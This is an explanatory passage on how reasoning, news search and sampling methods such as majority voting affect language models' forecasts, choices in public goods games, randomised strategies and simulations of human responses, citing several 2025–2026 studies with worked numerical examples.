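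In the main analysis, no prompt improved forecasts significantly. A simpler analysis favoured three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events had happened in the past. Schoenegger and colleagues then tried longer combined prompts and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, but again found no reliable improvement. A prompt written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, raised the Brier score by 0.023.

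### Forecasting with the news

Access to news has a much more consistent effect. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. The events took place after the models' training data ended or, where that date was unknown, after their release. At several dates before each event closed, a model gave a forecast either in a single response or after searching news articles published by then. The table shows five of the models. Most questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the scores add up the squared errors across all outcomes and can't be compared with the scores above.

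| Forecaster | Without tools | With research tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 |
| GLM-5 | 0.731 | 0.625 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market prices | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Research tools improved the scores of all 12 models. Without them, four of the 12 did worse than giving every outcome the same probability.

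The tools also gave the models more steps to reason in and a way to run calculations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of news. A comparison over time comes closer to doing so. From the first third of an event's forecasts to the last, the average score with tools improved from 0.670 to 0.606, while the score without tools stayed near 0.769. Most of the improvement came when there was more new evidence. Between one forecast and the next, the score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

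Reading the right things seems to matter more than searching often. Across the 12 models, improvement correlated more closely with how much new evidence a model noted down (0.74) than with how many searches it made (0.31). All 12 still did worse than the market, whose traders may have used information that wasn't in the news archive.

*Hindcast* (2026) reports similar results for smaller models. Access to an archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and Qwen3-32B improved most, from 0.234 to 0.179. The score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, got worse. A quarter of the archive provided most of the benefit. Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with a quarter of it and 63.4% with all of it.

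In an experiment in *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly updated its forecasts at very high reasoning effort while the researchers kept the news frozen at the first day. Its confidence kept growing without new evidence, and its final forecasts were worse than the baseline used for scoring. It did much better with daily news. Limiting the agent to one search query also led to very poor scores, so it needed to search, read and search again, as a ReAct agent does.

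Reasoning can make that searching more efficient. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.4 either searched freely and then built a numerical model of the event, or built the model first and then searched for the figures it needed. Building the model first roughly halved the average number of searches, from 23.9 to 11.7. It also gave a slightly better Brier score, 0.080 compared with 0.088, but with only 37 events this difference could easily be chance.

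A market price in the prompt can also outweigh the model's own reasoning. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that when models can see the market's price for an event, their forecasts converge on it without reliably beating it. That may well satisfy someone who wants the best available forecast, but a test of a reasoning method mostly measures how well the model copies the market if the price is visible.

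### Contributing to a shared pot

In a public goods game, the players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, which grows and is then divided equally among all of them. Suppose four players have 100 points each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. A player who keeps their points while the other three contribute gets 250, and the others get 150. A player earns 50 points more by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

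Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time in a game of this kind, while the reasoning model o1 contributed only 20% of the time. The two models differ in more than how much they reason, so a test on GPT-4o alone is cleaner. Prompting it to reason through several steps cut its contributions by roughly half. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning agents earned less in total.

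Whether reasoning improved these decisions depends on whose points count. An agent playing once for a client who wants the most points should keep its points, and written reasoning may simply have helped the model work that out. If the agent should maximise the group's total, keeping them was a worse decision. When the prompt doesn't state the aim, reasoning can change which aim the model pursues as well as how well it pursues it.

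### What a vote does to a random strategy

In some games a player has to be unpredictable. Suppose an agent sends a parcel by one of two roads each day, and a thief can watch only one of them. A parcel that gets through is worth €3 on the hill road and €7 on the valley road, and a stolen one is worth nothing. The agent's best strategy is to choose at random each day, with a 70% chance of taking the hill road. It then earns an average of 0.3 × €7 = €2.10 if the thief watches the hill road and 0.7 × €3 = €2.10 if the thief watches the valley road, so the thief can't reduce the agent's average earnings by switching roads.

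Now suppose a model chooses the hill road in exactly 70% of samples, and the program takes a vote of 21. The hill road wins if it gets at least 11 votes:

Σ_{k=11}^{21} C(21, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^{21−k} ≈ 0.974

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from 21. The agent now takes the hill road about 97% of the time. A thief who notices can watch that road every day and leave the agent with an average of 0.026 × €7, or about €0.18. Even a vote of five would raise the share of hill-road days from 70% to 84%.

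Each sample was a sound draw from a good strategy, but the vote settled on the most common answer, which made the resulting strategy a bad one. A program could avoid this by using a single sample, or by asking the model for probabilities and then drawing the move at random from them. The second option works only if the stated probabilities are good. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-4 give a probability for each button, no run got stuck, but the agent kept pressing all five buttons too evenly.

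### Simulated people and differing preferences

Researchers sometimes want a model to reproduce the whole range of choices that people make. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had models play the human subjects in nine published experiments on operations management, the study of how businesses manage things such as stock, queues and supply chains. In one experiment, people choose how much of a product to order before they know the demand. They tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one.

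The models often reproduced such effects, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from the human one. The researchers measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers in one distribution must move, on average, to match another. Suppose 60% of people order ten units and 40% order six. A simulation in which everyone orders ten gets the most common answer right, but its distance from the human data is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units. A perfect simulation would produce both orders in the right proportions, but taking a majority vote over many of its answers would almost always return ten and so bring back the error.

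Chain-of-thought prompting brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution in some of the experiments and moved them further away in others. Adjusting temperature and other sampling settings improved the fit more consistently. The study used no reasoning models, so it doesn't show how current models' built-in reasoning would affect the fit. Its results suggest caution about treating many samples from one model as a survey of people.

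The same caution applies when an agent chooses on somebody's behalf. Suppose the Lisbon traveller's two hotels both have rooms within the budget, but the Alba is on a quiet street and the Brisa is near the nightlife. If the model picks the Brisa in 60% of samples, a majority vote over 21 samples picks it about 83% of the time. Neither hotel is the correct answer, so the vote shows only which one the model picks most often. This traveller may care more about sleep, which the agent could find out by asking.
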